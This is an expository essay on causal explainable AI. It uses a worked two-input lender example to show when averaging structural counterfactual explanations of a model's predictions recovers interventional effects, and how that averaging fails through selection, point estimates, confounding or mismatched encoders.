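# Recovering interventional effects from counterfactual explanations of model behaviour

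## How-questions, interventions and counterfactuals

A lender uses a trained model to score loan applicants between 0 and 1 based on facts about them, and favours those with high scores. A regulator who wants to know how the scores depend on employment could ask how the average score would change if every applicant had a steady job. This question is about an intervention on the whole population. An applicant whom the lender turned down could ask what his own score would have been if he had had a steady job. That is a question about a counterfactual, a course of events that did not happen but could have, for one particular person.

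Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people, have built many tools that generate counterfactuals for single cases. Averaging the answers for every applicant might also answer the regulator's question about the population, but that depends on exactly what the applicant's question and the regulator's question mean. The literature has used the terms for both loosely.

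### What, how and why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, sorted explanatory questions into three classes and assigned a kind of reasoning to each. What-questions ("What event happened?") need associative reasoning, which means inferring from observed events which unobserved events may also have occurred. How-questions ("How did that event happen?") need interventionist reasoning, which means simulating a change in the situation and checking whether the event still happens. Why-questions need counterfactual reasoning, which means undoing events that happened and simulating others that did not. Miller considered why-questions the hardest because they also draw on the other two kinds of reasoning.

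The distinction between "how" and "why" in this scheme is slight. On Miller's account, a person who asks how an event happened wants the set of causes that, if removed, would prevent the event. Because the event has already happened, causal theorists usually treat such a test as counterfactual. The standard counterfactual question in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) is whether aspirin stopped a headache, which also concerns a cause without which the event would not have occurred. Miller also classed what-if questions as "how" questions because they concern what would happen in a different situation, and this is the part of the class that resembles later usage.

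In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme of "What?", "How?" and "Why not?" questions, in which "How?" means simulating a change and seeing what it does to a prediction. Their example is a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The model first predicts whether certain features that a radiologist would recognise are present, and then computes the grade from those features. In the example, it finds a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and outputs grade 2. To learn how bone spurs matter, a user switches that feature off and finds that the grade is still 2. The user has made one change and observed its effect, rather than searching for a change that would have prevented grade 2. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, likewise reserves "How?" for the way a model turns inputs into outputs, and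 counts an answer as correct when it gets the effects of manipulating the inputs right. From here on, "how-question" has this later sense of a question about the effect of a change on a prediction.

The word "how" doesn't reliably show whether a question is interventional or counterfactual. Karimi classes "How can I change my loan rejection?" as counterfactual because it starts from a decision the lender has already made. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) labels interventional questions "What if" and counterfactual ones "Why". Two medical questions in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) are more helpful than any of these labels. The interventional question is how the probability of heart failure changes if doctors persuade a patient to exercise regularly. The counterfactual question is whether a given patient would have had heart failure if he had started exercising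 a year earlier. Someone asking the counterfactual question already knows what happened to the patient and wants the answer to take that into account.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To state such questions exactly, causal theorists write down a structural causal model, or SCM. In the definition that Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give, an SCM has one equation for each variable,

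X_i := g_i(PA_i, U_i),

together with a probability distribution over all the U_i. PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents" in a causal diagram). U_i is the noise, meaning everything the model leaves out that makes one case differ from another. The functions g_i are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise, and two cases with the same noise and the same settings always come out alike. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. It runs in one direction only: the right-hand side determines the left, and one cannot rearrange the equation and treat the result as another causal law.

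An intervention is an edit to this list of equations. The intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation that determines X with X := x, leaving the other equations and the distribution of the noise unchanged. The new value affects variables downstream of X but not those upstream. If the SCM includes a predictor's output, usually written Ŷ, then the average of Ŷ in the edited model is the interventional mean, E[Ŷ|do(X=x)].

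Setting a variable is different from observing it. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine whose barometer shows the pressure in the boiler. A low reading normally indicates low pressure, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change and can't be inferred from the reading. Their medical example is closer to the cases that matter for explanation. The distribution of health outcomes among patients who received a drug describes a subpopulation chosen by doctors, while the distribution under do(drug) describes what would happen if all patients took the drug. If doctors give expensive drugs to the sickest patients, those drugs will be associated with bad outcomes even if they work as well as cheap ones.

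### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose version of causal theory most of this literature follows, arranged causal questions on three levels, which he and Dana Mackenzie called the ladder of causation. Miller's three classes come from this ladder. The table sets out the levels with two examples. One is about heating an apartment and comes from *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023). The other is about language models that refuse harmful requests and comes from *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). In that example, "activations" are the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt.

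| Level | Heating an apartment | Refusal by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association, p(y \| x) | Is the apartment likely to be warm, given that the heating is on? | Do certain activations go together with refusal? |
| Intervention, p(y \| do(x)) | Will the apartment get warm if I turn the heating on? | Does replacing the activations with a fixed value change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual, p(y_x′ \| x, y) | How comfortable would the apartment have been if I had kept the heating off? | For one harmful prompt that the model complied with, which change to the activations would have caused a refusal? |

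Evidence from a lower level does not settle a question at a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers often forget this. If refusal is predictable from the activations at some layer, the two are associated, but the layer may not compute refusal. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate over a set of test prompts, that is an interventional finding, but it does not show what would have happened on one particular prompt.

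The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is less familiar than the difference between correlation and causation. A dice game from the online tutorial *What is a Counterfactual* shows where it comes from. A player names a number, a dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if the number is within one of the roll. Mary names 2, so she wins on a 1, 2 or 3, which is half the time. Naming 4 would also win half the time, on a 3, 4 or 5. These are interventional facts, and anyone who could make Mary play each number often enough could learn them without knowing the rules.

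Suppose Mary names 2 in a single round and loses. The die must have shown 4, 5 or 6. If she had named 4 and the roll had been the same, she would have won in two of those three cases, so her chance would have been 2/3. But suppose the dealer, out of habit, picks which hand to roll with according to the number the player names. Then naming 4 would have led to a different roll. We can't infer anything about that roll from her loss with 2, so her chance goes back to 1/2. No experiment on win rates can distinguish the two dealers, because players instructed to name a given number would win equally often with either. To choose between 2/3 and 1/2, one has to know how the game uses its randomness, in particular whether the roll stays the same when the player's choice changes.

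### Computing a structural counterfactual

An SCM contains that knowledge, because its equations specify how the noise enters. Given an SCM and some evidence e about a case, one computes what the case would have looked like under X=x in three steps:

1. Infer the noise from the evidence (abduction).
2. Replace the equation for X with X := x (action).
3. Recompute the other variables from the edited equations and the inferred noise (prediction).

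The result is a structural counterfactual. When the quantity of interest is the predictor's output, the notation is Ŷ_x given e.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a numerical example in which X := U_X and Y := 3X + U_Y, and both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5 and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 1. The observation implies that U_Y = 6.5 − 3×2 = 0.5. Setting X to 1 and keeping that noise gives Y = 3×1 + 0.5 = 3.5, with no uncertainty. The intervention do(X=1) instead gives Y a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, because it doesn't use the observation to infer U_Y.

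Here the evidence determines the noise exactly. Usually it only narrows the noise down, as Mary's loss narrowed the die to three faces, and the counterfactual is then a probability distribution. Kaddour and colleagues describe an intervention as using the prior distribution of the noise and a counterfactual as using the posterior, the distribution after accounting for the evidence. Averaging the posteriors over all the evidence that might turn up gives back the prior, which is why one can hope to recover interventional means from counterfactuals.

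A counterfactual also differs from a forecast. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe a patient who took treatment A and got worse. A's failure may reveal a rare condition for which treatment B would have worked, but B may not work now because the patient may have changed since. Some critics call counterfactuals unscientific because no one can go back and check them, though people seem to reason with them from early childhood.

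In explainable AI, "counterfactual" has a second, longer-established meaning. As Carloni and colleagues point out, a "counterfactual explanation" there is usually the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction, and finding one requires no inference about noise. "Structural counterfactual" always refers to the three-step quantity.

### The predictor's output and the world outside it

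When the system under study is a predictor, its output Ŷ is also easily confused with the outcome Y that it is meant to predict. For the lender, Ŷ is a score and Y is whether the borrower repays. An applicant who forges an employment record raises Ŷ without becoming more likely to repay.

The other is the difference between changing a number in the model's input and changing the thing that the number records. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the true features of an object from the values that someone plugs into the algorithm. Ordinarily the two are equal. An analyst can break the link, though, by feeding in a value that does not match the object while leaving the remaining inputs alone. The interventional mean is then easy to write down. It is the average of f, the trained predictor, with the chosen input held at x and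 the other inputs drawn from their ordinary joint distribution:

E[Ŷ|do(X=x)] = E[f(x, other inputs)].

Computing it requires knowing only that inputs cause outputs, not how jobs, savings and incomes affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues raised the point because of a dispute over Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Computing them requires averaging over "dropped" inputs, and some researchers used the distribution of those inputs conditional on the remaining ones. That amounts to observing where one should intervene. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function does not depend on x₂, yet conditional averaging gives x₂ a credit of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is 1/4 when both inputs are 1. Interventional averaging correctly gives it zero.

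What one learns by changing inputs is a fact about the predictor, and it may have no counterpart outside. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. In a model fitted to data on both, raising the figure for ice-cream sales raises the predicted number of drownings. Selling more ice cream drowns nobody. They went on to ask when such an effect does carry over, and proved that an input has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when it is a direct cause of the real outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

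- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely;
- the independences in the data match those in the causal structure;
- no variable is unobserved;
- no input is an effect of the outcome.

Few real predictors meet all of these conditions, and when some causes are unobserved, inputs that are not causes can also show an effect. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem covers only direct causes. A variable that acts on the outcome entirely through other inputs will show no effect in the model, even if it has a large effect in the world.

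An intermediate question, and most likely the one the regulator has in mind, is what the model would output if we changed the thing itself, let its consequences play out in the person's life, and then ran the model on the resulting person. The output is still Ŷ, so the accuracy of the lender's predictions does not matter. But the answer depends on an SCM of the world as well as on f, because we need to know which other inputs would have changed as a result.

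### A lender with two inputs

An invented example with small numbers keeps these quantities apart. Let X be a steady job, with X=1 for people who have one. A fair coin assigns jobs, so each person gets one with probability 0.5. Let Z be savings, with Z=1 for people who have some. Jobs help people save:

P(Z=1|do(X=0)) = 0.3 and P(Z=1|do(X=1)) = 0.6.

The lender's records are accurate, and its model computes the score

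Ŷ = f(X, Z) = 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.5Z.

Someone with neither a job nor savings therefore scores 0.2. The score is 0.3 with only a job, 0.7 with only savings, and 0.8 with both. The predictor has no noise. Apart from the coin, the only noise is in the equation for savings, Z := g(X, U_Z), where U_Z covers rent, family, habits and whatever else determines whether a person saves.

If everyone had a steady job, 60% of people would have savings, and the average score would be

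E[Ŷ|do(X=1)] = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.60.

If nobody had one, it would be

E[Ŷ|do(X=0)] = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35.

So steady work raises the average score by 0.25. Of this, 0.10 comes from the weight that f gives to employment, and 0.15 comes through savings. Because jobs are assigned by coin flip, the average score among people who have a job is also 0.60, so observing and intervening give the same result. The results would probably differ among real applicants because, for instance, rich parents might make it easier both to get a job and to save.

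If a programmer overwrote the employment field and left the savings field alone, the effect would be smaller. In the current population, 45% of people have savings, so the average score would be 0.525 with the employment field at 1 and 0.425 with it at 0, a difference of 0.10. Both 0.10 and 0.25 are correct effects of "employment" on the score, and a regulator who does not specify which intervention they mean could get either. In the lender example, do(X=x) always means changing the job itself, with savings free to respond. Neither figure concerns repayment, since Y does not appear in the example.

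Consider an applicant with no job and no savings, whose score was 0.2. He wants to know what his score would have been if he had had a steady job, which is Ŷ_{X=1} given X=0, Z=0. The figure of 0.60 is an average over everyone, including people who would have had savings with or without a job, and we know he is not one of them. Applying the three steps to him would mean inferring his U_Z from his lack of savings, setting X to 1, and putting both through g, but the example specifies only how often people save with and without a job, not g itself.

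## When averaged counterfactuals equal the effect of an intervention

The regulator's figure of 0.60 came from the share of people who would save if everyone had a job. Anyone who could compute every applicant's counterfactual score under X=1 and averaged the results would get 0.60 again. The same thing happens in any SCM, under conditions that are easy to state and easy to break. In symbols, the averaging identity is

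Σ_e P(e) E[Ŷ_x | e] = E[Ŷ|do(X=x)],

where e runs over everything one might observe about a case and P(e) is how often one would observe it.

### The proof

Once the noise in an SCM has a definite value, so does everything else. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, define the probability of a counterfactual event on this basis, as the total probability of the noise settings at which the event happens. Let u be one setting of all the noise in the model, including the noise in the equation for X, and let Ŷ_x(u) be the output at that setting once X := x has replaced the equation for X. The three-step procedure then amounts to

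E[Ŷ_x | e] = Σ_u P(u | e) Ŷ_x(u).

Abduction supplies P(u|e), while action and prediction supply Ŷ_x(u). Weighting each answer by P(e) and adding them up gives

Σ_e P(e) E[Ŷ_x | e] = Σ_e P(e) Σ_u P(u | e) Ŷ_x(u)

= Σ_u Ŷ_x(u) Σ_e P(e) P(u | e)

= Σ_u Ŷ_x(u) P(u)

= E[Ŷ_x]

= E[Ŷ|do(X=x)].

The second line changes the order of the sums, which is allowed because Ŷ_x(u) does not depend on e. The third holds because averaging P(u|e) over e gives P(u). The fourth is the definition of an average. The last holds because do(X=x) changes the equations in the same way as the counterfactual and does not change the noise distribution. With continuous noise, integrals replace the sums.

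The third line is the key step. Peyrard and West (2020), in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, write abduction as an application of Bayes' rule, P(u|e) = P(e|u)P(u)/P(e). Multiplying by P(e) leaves P(e|u)P(u), and summing that over e leaves P(u), since every noise setting must produce some observation. In other words, conditioning on the evidence divides a population into groups, and recombining the groups in proportion to their size counts everyone once.

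The amount of evidence therefore makes no difference to the average. Peyrard and West treat an intervention as a counterfactual with no evidence, in which case every applicant's answer is 0.60. More evidence spreads the answers out around the same mean. They also proved that two SCMs that agree on all counterfactuals agree on all interventions. However, two SCMs can agree on all interventions and still disagree on counterfactuals. According to Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, individual counterfactuals determine the joint distribution of outcomes under different treatments in the population, which in turn determines the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but neither step can be reversed.

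The proof relies on five conditions:

- One SCM supplies the equations, the noise distribution, the posteriors and the frequencies of the evidence.
- The weights P(e) are frequencies before the intervention.
- The average covers all cases, or a random sample of them.
- X takes the same value x in every counterfactual.
- Each counterfactual uses the full posterior over the noise.

The SCM in the first condition has to contain both the predictor and the process that generates its inputs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) describes such a model for classifiers of celebrity photographs. Noise determines a person's attributes. The attributes and a second kind of noise, which covers everything else in the picture, determine the image, and the image determines the prediction Ŷ. Averaging counterfactual predictions in such a model requires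 inferring both kinds of noise.

The noise must also stay the same when X changes. Some philosophers and computer scientists prefer "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws intact and suppose that earlier conditions were different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that the actual and imagined worlds then need not share their background conditions. "If he had had a job" might then mean "if he had grown up in a richer family", and the proof gives no reason to expect the average to be 0.60.

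### The lender's applicants, group by group

The lender example did not specify how any one person's savings respond to a job. If a job never reduces savings, the 30% of people who would save without a job would also save with one. Since 60% would save if everyone had a job, another 30% save only with a job, and the remaining 40% never save. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, reason the same way about radiotherapy after breast-cancer surgery. In a trial, 86% of patients who had radiotherapy stayed free of recurrence, compared with 61% of those who did not have it. If radiotherapy never causes a recurrence, 25% of patients stay free of recurrence only if they have it.

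The noise U_Z is the type of saver, and a coin flip independent of U_Z still assigns the jobs. An observer who sees only whether each applicant has a job and whether they have savings can sort applicants into four groups.

| Job and savings (X, Z) | Share of applicants | Types of saver in the group | Mean score under do(X=1) | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.35 | 3/7 save only with a job, 4/7 never save | 0.514 | 0.18 |
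| (0, 1) | 0.15 | all save regardless | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | all never save | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| (1, 1) | 0.30 | half save regardless, half only with a job | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The last column adds up to 0.60.

The rejected applicant belongs to the first group. Half of all applicants have no job. Of these, 30% would save if they had one and 40% would not save either way, which is 15% and 20% of all applicants. His posterior probabilities of being each type are therefore 3/7 and 4/7, and his expected score with a job is 3/7 × 0.8 + 4/7 × 0.3 = 0.514. Each person in his group would score either 0.8 or 0.3 with a job, never 0.514, and we can't tell which from the evidence. A different assumption about who would save with or without a job could change the 0.514, but the average over all applicants would stay at 0.60.

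Applicants who already have a job keep their real scores because of the consistency rule, under which setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) illustrate the rule with loans in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*. Setting applicants' income to "high" does not alter the decisions for those whose income was already high.

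### Averaging over the wrong people

Suppose the lender turns down everyone who scores below 0.5. The rejected are then exactly the people without savings, who make up 55% of applicants. They are also the people most likely to ask for an explanation. A lender that worked out counterfactual scores only when someone complained, and later averaged its files, would get

(0.18 + 0.06) / 0.55 = 0.436

instead of 0.60. Nothing is wrong with any single score in the files. The figure 0.436 correctly describes how the rejected applicants would have scored on average if they had all had jobs, which is a different question from the regulator's. Adding the approved applicants, who would average 0.8 and make up 45% of the total, brings the answer back to 0.60.

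Galhotra and colleagues draw the same distinction with an example about repayment periods. It is an interventional question how many applicants the lender would approve if they all chose to repay over 24 months. But how many of the applicants it refused would have been approved if they had chosen 24 months is a counterfactual question, which the do-operator can't express. Their explanation tool, LEWIS, reports a "sufficiency score", the probability that changing an attribute would have turned a negative decision into a positive one. This score is defined only for people who got the negative decision and lacked the attribute value in question, so averaging it over them does not give the effect of an intervention on everyone.

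An average over every applicant can also use the wrong weights. At present 55% of applicants have no savings, but only 40% would have none if everyone had a job. Weighting the mean counterfactual scores of those now without and with savings by these hypothetical shares gives 0.4 × 0.436 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.655. This counts part of the effect of jobs twice, because applicants who would start saving raise both the mean score of their present group and the weight of the other group.

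Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a similar confusion with an example about education, skill and pay. In their model, a college education and work experience both raise skill, and pay depends on skill alone. Some people who now have a given skill level did not go to college, and would have been more skilled and better paid if they had. An analyst who instead sends everybody to college and then looks at those who end up at that skill level selects a different group, in which college makes no difference to pay. In the lender example, the corresponding figures are 0.436 for people who have no savings now and 0.3 for people who would still have none after getting a job.

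The requirement that everyone gets the same x is easy to overlook, because explanations for individuals often propose individual changes. If each applicant's counterfactual reverses his own employment status, the average in the lender example is 0.475, which differs from both the mean with universal employment (0.60) and the mean with none (0.35). Such an average describes the effect of a policy that treats people differently according to their starting values. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell discuss the policy of giving every patient an extra 5 mg/l of insulin. They warn that one cannot predict its effect from experiments that set everyone's insulin to the same level, since patients who react strongly to insulin may already have lowered their own. Shpitser and Pearl show that averaging counterfactuals gives the right answer for such a policy if each patient's counterfactual uses his own new dose.

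### Using one noise value for each person

The posterior for the rejected applicant is awkward to work with, and one might prefer to settle on the likeliest explanation of his case. People who never save outnumber people who save only with a job by four to three in his group. If an analyst treats everyone in it as the likelier type, the group's mean score under do(X=1) falls from 0.514 to 0.3, and the average over all applicants becomes

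0.35 × 0.3 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.525.

The shortcut causes no error in the other three groups. Two of them contain a single type of saver, and in the (1, 1) group both types score 0.8 with a job. All of the error comes from the 15% of applicants who have no job and no savings but would save if they had a job. The shortcut leaves this type out of the population and assigns each of these applicants 0.5 less than they would score with a job, which lowers the average by 0.075.

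The shortcut is still the best way to guess an individual's type. In the (0, 0) group it is right 4/7 (57%) of the time, while drawing a type at random from the posterior is right (3/7)² + (4/7)² = 51% of the time. Over a large population, however, the random draws give an average of 0.60. An explanation method can therefore become less accurate about the average as it becomes more accurate about individuals.

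Taking the mean of the posterior instead of its most likely value doesn't help here. Let U_Z be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose a person saves without a job if U_Z is below 0.3 and with a job if it is below 0.6. This gives the same three types as before. For a person with no job and no savings, U_Z is between 0.3 and 1, with a mean of 0.65. Since 0.65 is above 0.6, the analyst concludes that the person would not save even with a job, and the overall average is again 0.525.

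A single value is enough in two situations. One is a linear model, for which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the formula

E[Y_x | e] = E[Y | e] + τ(x − E[X | e]),

where τ is the change in the mean of Y when X goes up by one unit. To find a counterfactual, one takes the best estimate of Y given the evidence and adds the change that moving X to x would bring. Averaging both sides over e gives E[Y] + τ(x − E[X]), which is the interventional mean. Only averages enter the formula, so the posterior mean contains all the information it needs. Few modern predictors are linear in this way.

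The other situation is a model in which the evidence determines the noise exactly, as in Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's numerical example. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that the posterior shrinks to a point when the model is bijective in its noise, meaning that each noise setting produces a different observation. The savings equation can't be bijective, because there are three types of saver but only two possible outcomes.

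### When people with jobs differ from people without

So far, a coin flip has decided who gets a job, so people with and without jobs are alike in every other respect. Now suppose that the same family circumstances help people both to find work and to save. The three types still make up 30%, 30% and 40% of people, but now 80% of those who save with or without a job have one, compared with 50% of those who save only with a job and 20% of those who never save. Overall, 47% of people have a job.

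The interventional mean under do(X=1) is still 0.60, because the intervention gives everyone a job and the mix of types has not changed. The average score of people who actually have jobs is now higher, at 0.715, since they are mostly people who would save anyway. By the consistency rule this is also their average counterfactual score under X=1. People without jobs would average only 0.498 if they had them. Neither figure answers the regulator's question, but together they do:

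0.47 × 0.715 + 0.53 × 0.498 = 0.60.

The averaging identity still holds under confounding, but one group's answer can't be taken as everyone's. Confounding also makes it harder to meet the first condition, that the same SCM is used throughout. Suppose an analyst takes the frequencies of the four groups from this new population but keeps the counterfactual scores from the coin-flip model, including 0.514 for people who have neither a job nor savings. The average comes out at 0.626, but the score for that group is wrong. It should now be 0.460, because fewer than a third of its members would save if they had a job.

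The effect of treatment on the treated is the average difference that X=1 makes to people who already have X=1, and the effect on the untreated is the average difference it would make to everyone else. In the confounded example, jobs add 0.260 to the scores of people who have them and would add 0.242 to the scores of people who don't. The population average is 0.25, as before. The observed scores of the two groups differ by 0.458 on average, nearly twice the average effect of having a job.

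Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain why a government might care about the effect on the treated. Suppose a randomised pilot shows that a job-training programme works, and the government then opens it to anyone who wants to enrol. Graduates of the open programme find jobs at an even higher rate than those in the pilot. Critics say that people who enrol by choice are more resourceful and might have found work anyway. Answering them requires the hiring rate that the graduates would have had without training, which can't be observed.

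When X has only two values, one can get the missing number by subtraction. *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, a set of online course notes, works through the algebra for a medical treatment, and Pearl, Glymour and Jewell set it as an exercise. Splitting the interventional mean by observed X gives

E[Ŷ|do(X=1)] = P(X=1) E[Ŷ | X=1] + P(X=0) E[Ŷ_1 | X=0].

An experiment supplies the left-hand side. Ordinary records supply everything on the right apart from the last term, so

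E[Ŷ_1 | X=0] = (0.60 − 0.47 × 0.715) / 0.53 = 0.498.

Subtracting the untreated group's actual average score, 0.257, from their counterfactual average gives the effect on the untreated. This calculation uses no assumption about types of saver. We can therefore recover a counterfactual average for a large group by combining an experiment with observations, even though we cannot recover the counterfactual for any one member.

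When X has more than two values, there are too many unknowns. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a hypothetical casino with four slot machines that can detect whether a gambler is drunk. Drunkenness and blinking lights determine which machine a gambler prefers, and the casino has programmed each machine to pay out least often to the people who prefer it. Gamblers who choose their own machines win 20% of the time. When an inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, they win 40% of the time. This is above the legal minimum of 30%, so the inspector clears the casino of wrongdoing.

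The four equally large groups of gamblers have win rates of 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 on the first machine, which average to the inspector's 0.40. But we can calculate only the average for the other three groups, about 0.47, from the inspector's figure and the observed 0.20. To find the separate rates, Forney and colleagues proposed asking gamblers which machine they intend to play and then assigning them to machines at random. The intention carries the same information about drunkenness and lights as the choice would, but the gambler has not yet acted on it.

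An analyst who has measured the confounding variables doesn't need an experiment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell divide people into groups that are alike in those variables, find the average outcome at X=x in each group, and weight these averages by each group's share of the people of interest. Using shares of the whole population gives the interventional mean, while using shares of people without jobs gives their counterfactual average. Shpitser and Pearl show that when some variables are unobserved, observational data can be enough to compute the interventional mean but not the counterfactual average. This can't happen when X has only two values, because the subtraction would then give the counterfactual average from the interventional mean.

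Writers disagree about where the effect on the treated belongs on Pearl's ladder. Its notation combines an observed value of X with a different hypothetical value, which usually indicates a counterfactual. Wu and Wang still put it on the interventional level because it compares two averages within one group and does not depend on how the two outcomes are related in any individual. They point out that the label does not change whether data can determine the effect.

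### Learned encoders

In real applications nobody knows the types of saver in advance, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the equations of an SCM. They usually train a generator, which turns noise and causes into an observation, such as an image, and an encoder, which infers from an observation the noise that might have produced it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, describe the encoder as supplying the posterior for counterfactuals, while interventions still draw their noise from the prior P(u).

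Let q(u|e) be the encoder's distribution over the noise, which may differ from the true posterior P(u|e). Repeating the proof with q in place of P shows that the averaged counterfactuals equal

Σ_u q̄(u) Ŷ_x(u), where q̄(u) = Σ_e P(e) q(u | e).

The distribution q̄ is the pooled result of running the encoder on every case in the data. If q̄ matches the prior, the average of the counterfactuals equals the interventional mean of the learned model. If it does not, these two averages may still agree by chance for a particular predictor, but they would differ for some other predictor. When the generator also uses facts carried over from the case, such as a person's age, the match must hold at each age, not just overall.

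The most-likely-type shortcut fails this test because it puts 55% of applicants in the "never save" category, compared with 40% in the prior. It would pass the more common test of whether the inferred noise reproduces the original observation. A person who never saves has no savings when he has no job, which matches his record exactly. Vishnubhatla and colleagues make a related distinction between abduction, which returns a posterior under a stated causal model, and inversion, which only finds some internal state from which the generator can rebuild the image. They note that inversion by itself guarantees nothing about counterfactuals.

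Image models handle this uncertainty in different ways. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) points out that one image may be compatible with many noise values, and hence with many counterfactual images. The experiments in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) use only the mean of the encoder's posterior for an image's high-level content, so each image has one counterfactual. This is reasonable when the goal is a single clear picture, but as with U_Z, the pooled means will generally be less spread out than the prior.

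*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) reports that an earlier framework, whose encoder had learned to infer the noise with almost no uncertainty, had difficulty producing realistic images from randomly drawn noise and could not represent uncertainty about counterfactuals. Poor random samples would be expected if the noise used to train the generator did not match the prior. The replacement model draws several noise values for each image and computes the mean and spread of the resulting counterfactuals. Other architectures have trouble at an earlier stage. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) found that the training objective of one based on a generative adversarial network did not make the encoder recover the noise accurately, and reconstructions were poor.

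A simulator makes the condition easier to meet because the noise is known. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes an encoder for a simulated mobile network. The researchers drew noise from the prior, ran the simulator with random settings, such as the number of devices and the traffic, and trained the encoder to recover the noise from the settings and the output. For each new case, they sampled from the encoder's posterior instead of taking its peak. If the encoder has learned well and the new cases resemble the training cases, the samples pooled across cases should follow the prior.

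Even with a perfect encoder, the averaged posteriors will not match the prior if the learned model generates cases with different frequencies from the real data. The analyst who combined coin-flip posteriors with a confounded population had this problem. Each calculation followed Bayes' rule exactly, but the average was still 0.626. A match with the prior also does not show that the learned model is right about the world. If the model represents confounding as an effect of X, its interventional mean will be wrong, and averaging its counterfactuals will give the same wrong mean.

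An encoder can also match the prior while being useless for individuals. Suppose it ignores the evidence and always returns P(u). The average counterfactual score under X=1 is then exactly right, but every applicant has the same expected score of 0.60, including those who already have a job and a real score of 0.8.

An analyst can test the pooled noise by setting X=x in the generator and running it twice, once with noise drawn from the prior and once with noise that the encoder inferred from a random sample of real cases. If the average outputs differ by more than sampling error, the averaged counterfactuals do not give the learned model's interventional mean. The run with prior noise gives that mean without using the encoder.

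## The case for computing counterfactuals and averaging them

Suppose the lender had the correct SCM and computed the score each applicant would have had with a steady job. The rejected applicant could have expected a score of 0.514, rejected applicants as a group would have averaged 0.436, and all applicants together would have averaged 0.60. A lender that had estimated only the interventional mean would know the 0.60 but could not derive the other two figures from it. The main argument for building explanation tools around counterfactuals is that, if the model is correct, they provide answers for individuals, and the averaging identity guarantees that their mean is the right answer for the population.

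### Scores for one person, a group or everyone

Galhotra and colleagues built LEWIS on this argument. They point out that one can write every interventional query as a counterfactual query with no evidence, but not the reverse. In their example of the 24-month repayment period, an analyst who adjusts for gender and age can use past records to estimate what the approval rate would be if everyone chose that period. Those records are generally not enough to estimate what the rate would have been among the applicants whom the lender refused, had they chosen it.

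Interventional models can still be used to study some subgroups. Choosing a different repayment period does not change anyone's age or gender, so the model can be used to calculate the approval rate among older women under do(24 months). The difficulty arises when the group is defined by something that X affects, such as a refusal or a lack of savings, and people who want a decision explained usually belong to such a group.

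Alongside the sufficiency score described earlier, LEWIS reports a necessity score, which is the probability that a positive decision would have been negative if an attribute had been different. A third score is the probability that the decision would be positive with one value of the attribute and negative with another. LEWIS can compute all three for one person, for a group the user chooses, or for the whole population. In a demonstration on German credit data, one rejected applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture, and one approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his credit history had been worse.

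The lender example shows how these scores fit together. The lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5, which means those with savings. If a job never reduces savings, the sufficiency score of a job is 3/7, or 43%, because that is the share of refused, jobless applicants who would save if they had one. The necessity score is 50%, because half of the approved jobholders would have no savings without their jobs. Galhotra and colleagues proved that, for an attribute with two values, weighting these scores by the sizes of the groups they describe gives the third score:

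0.30 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.43 = 0.30.

So a job makes the difference between refusal and approval for 30% of applicants. The approval rate would also rise by 30 percentage points, from 30% if nobody had a job to 60% if everyone did. The two figures match because no applicant loses savings by getting a job. If some did, their losses would offset part of the rise in the approval rate.

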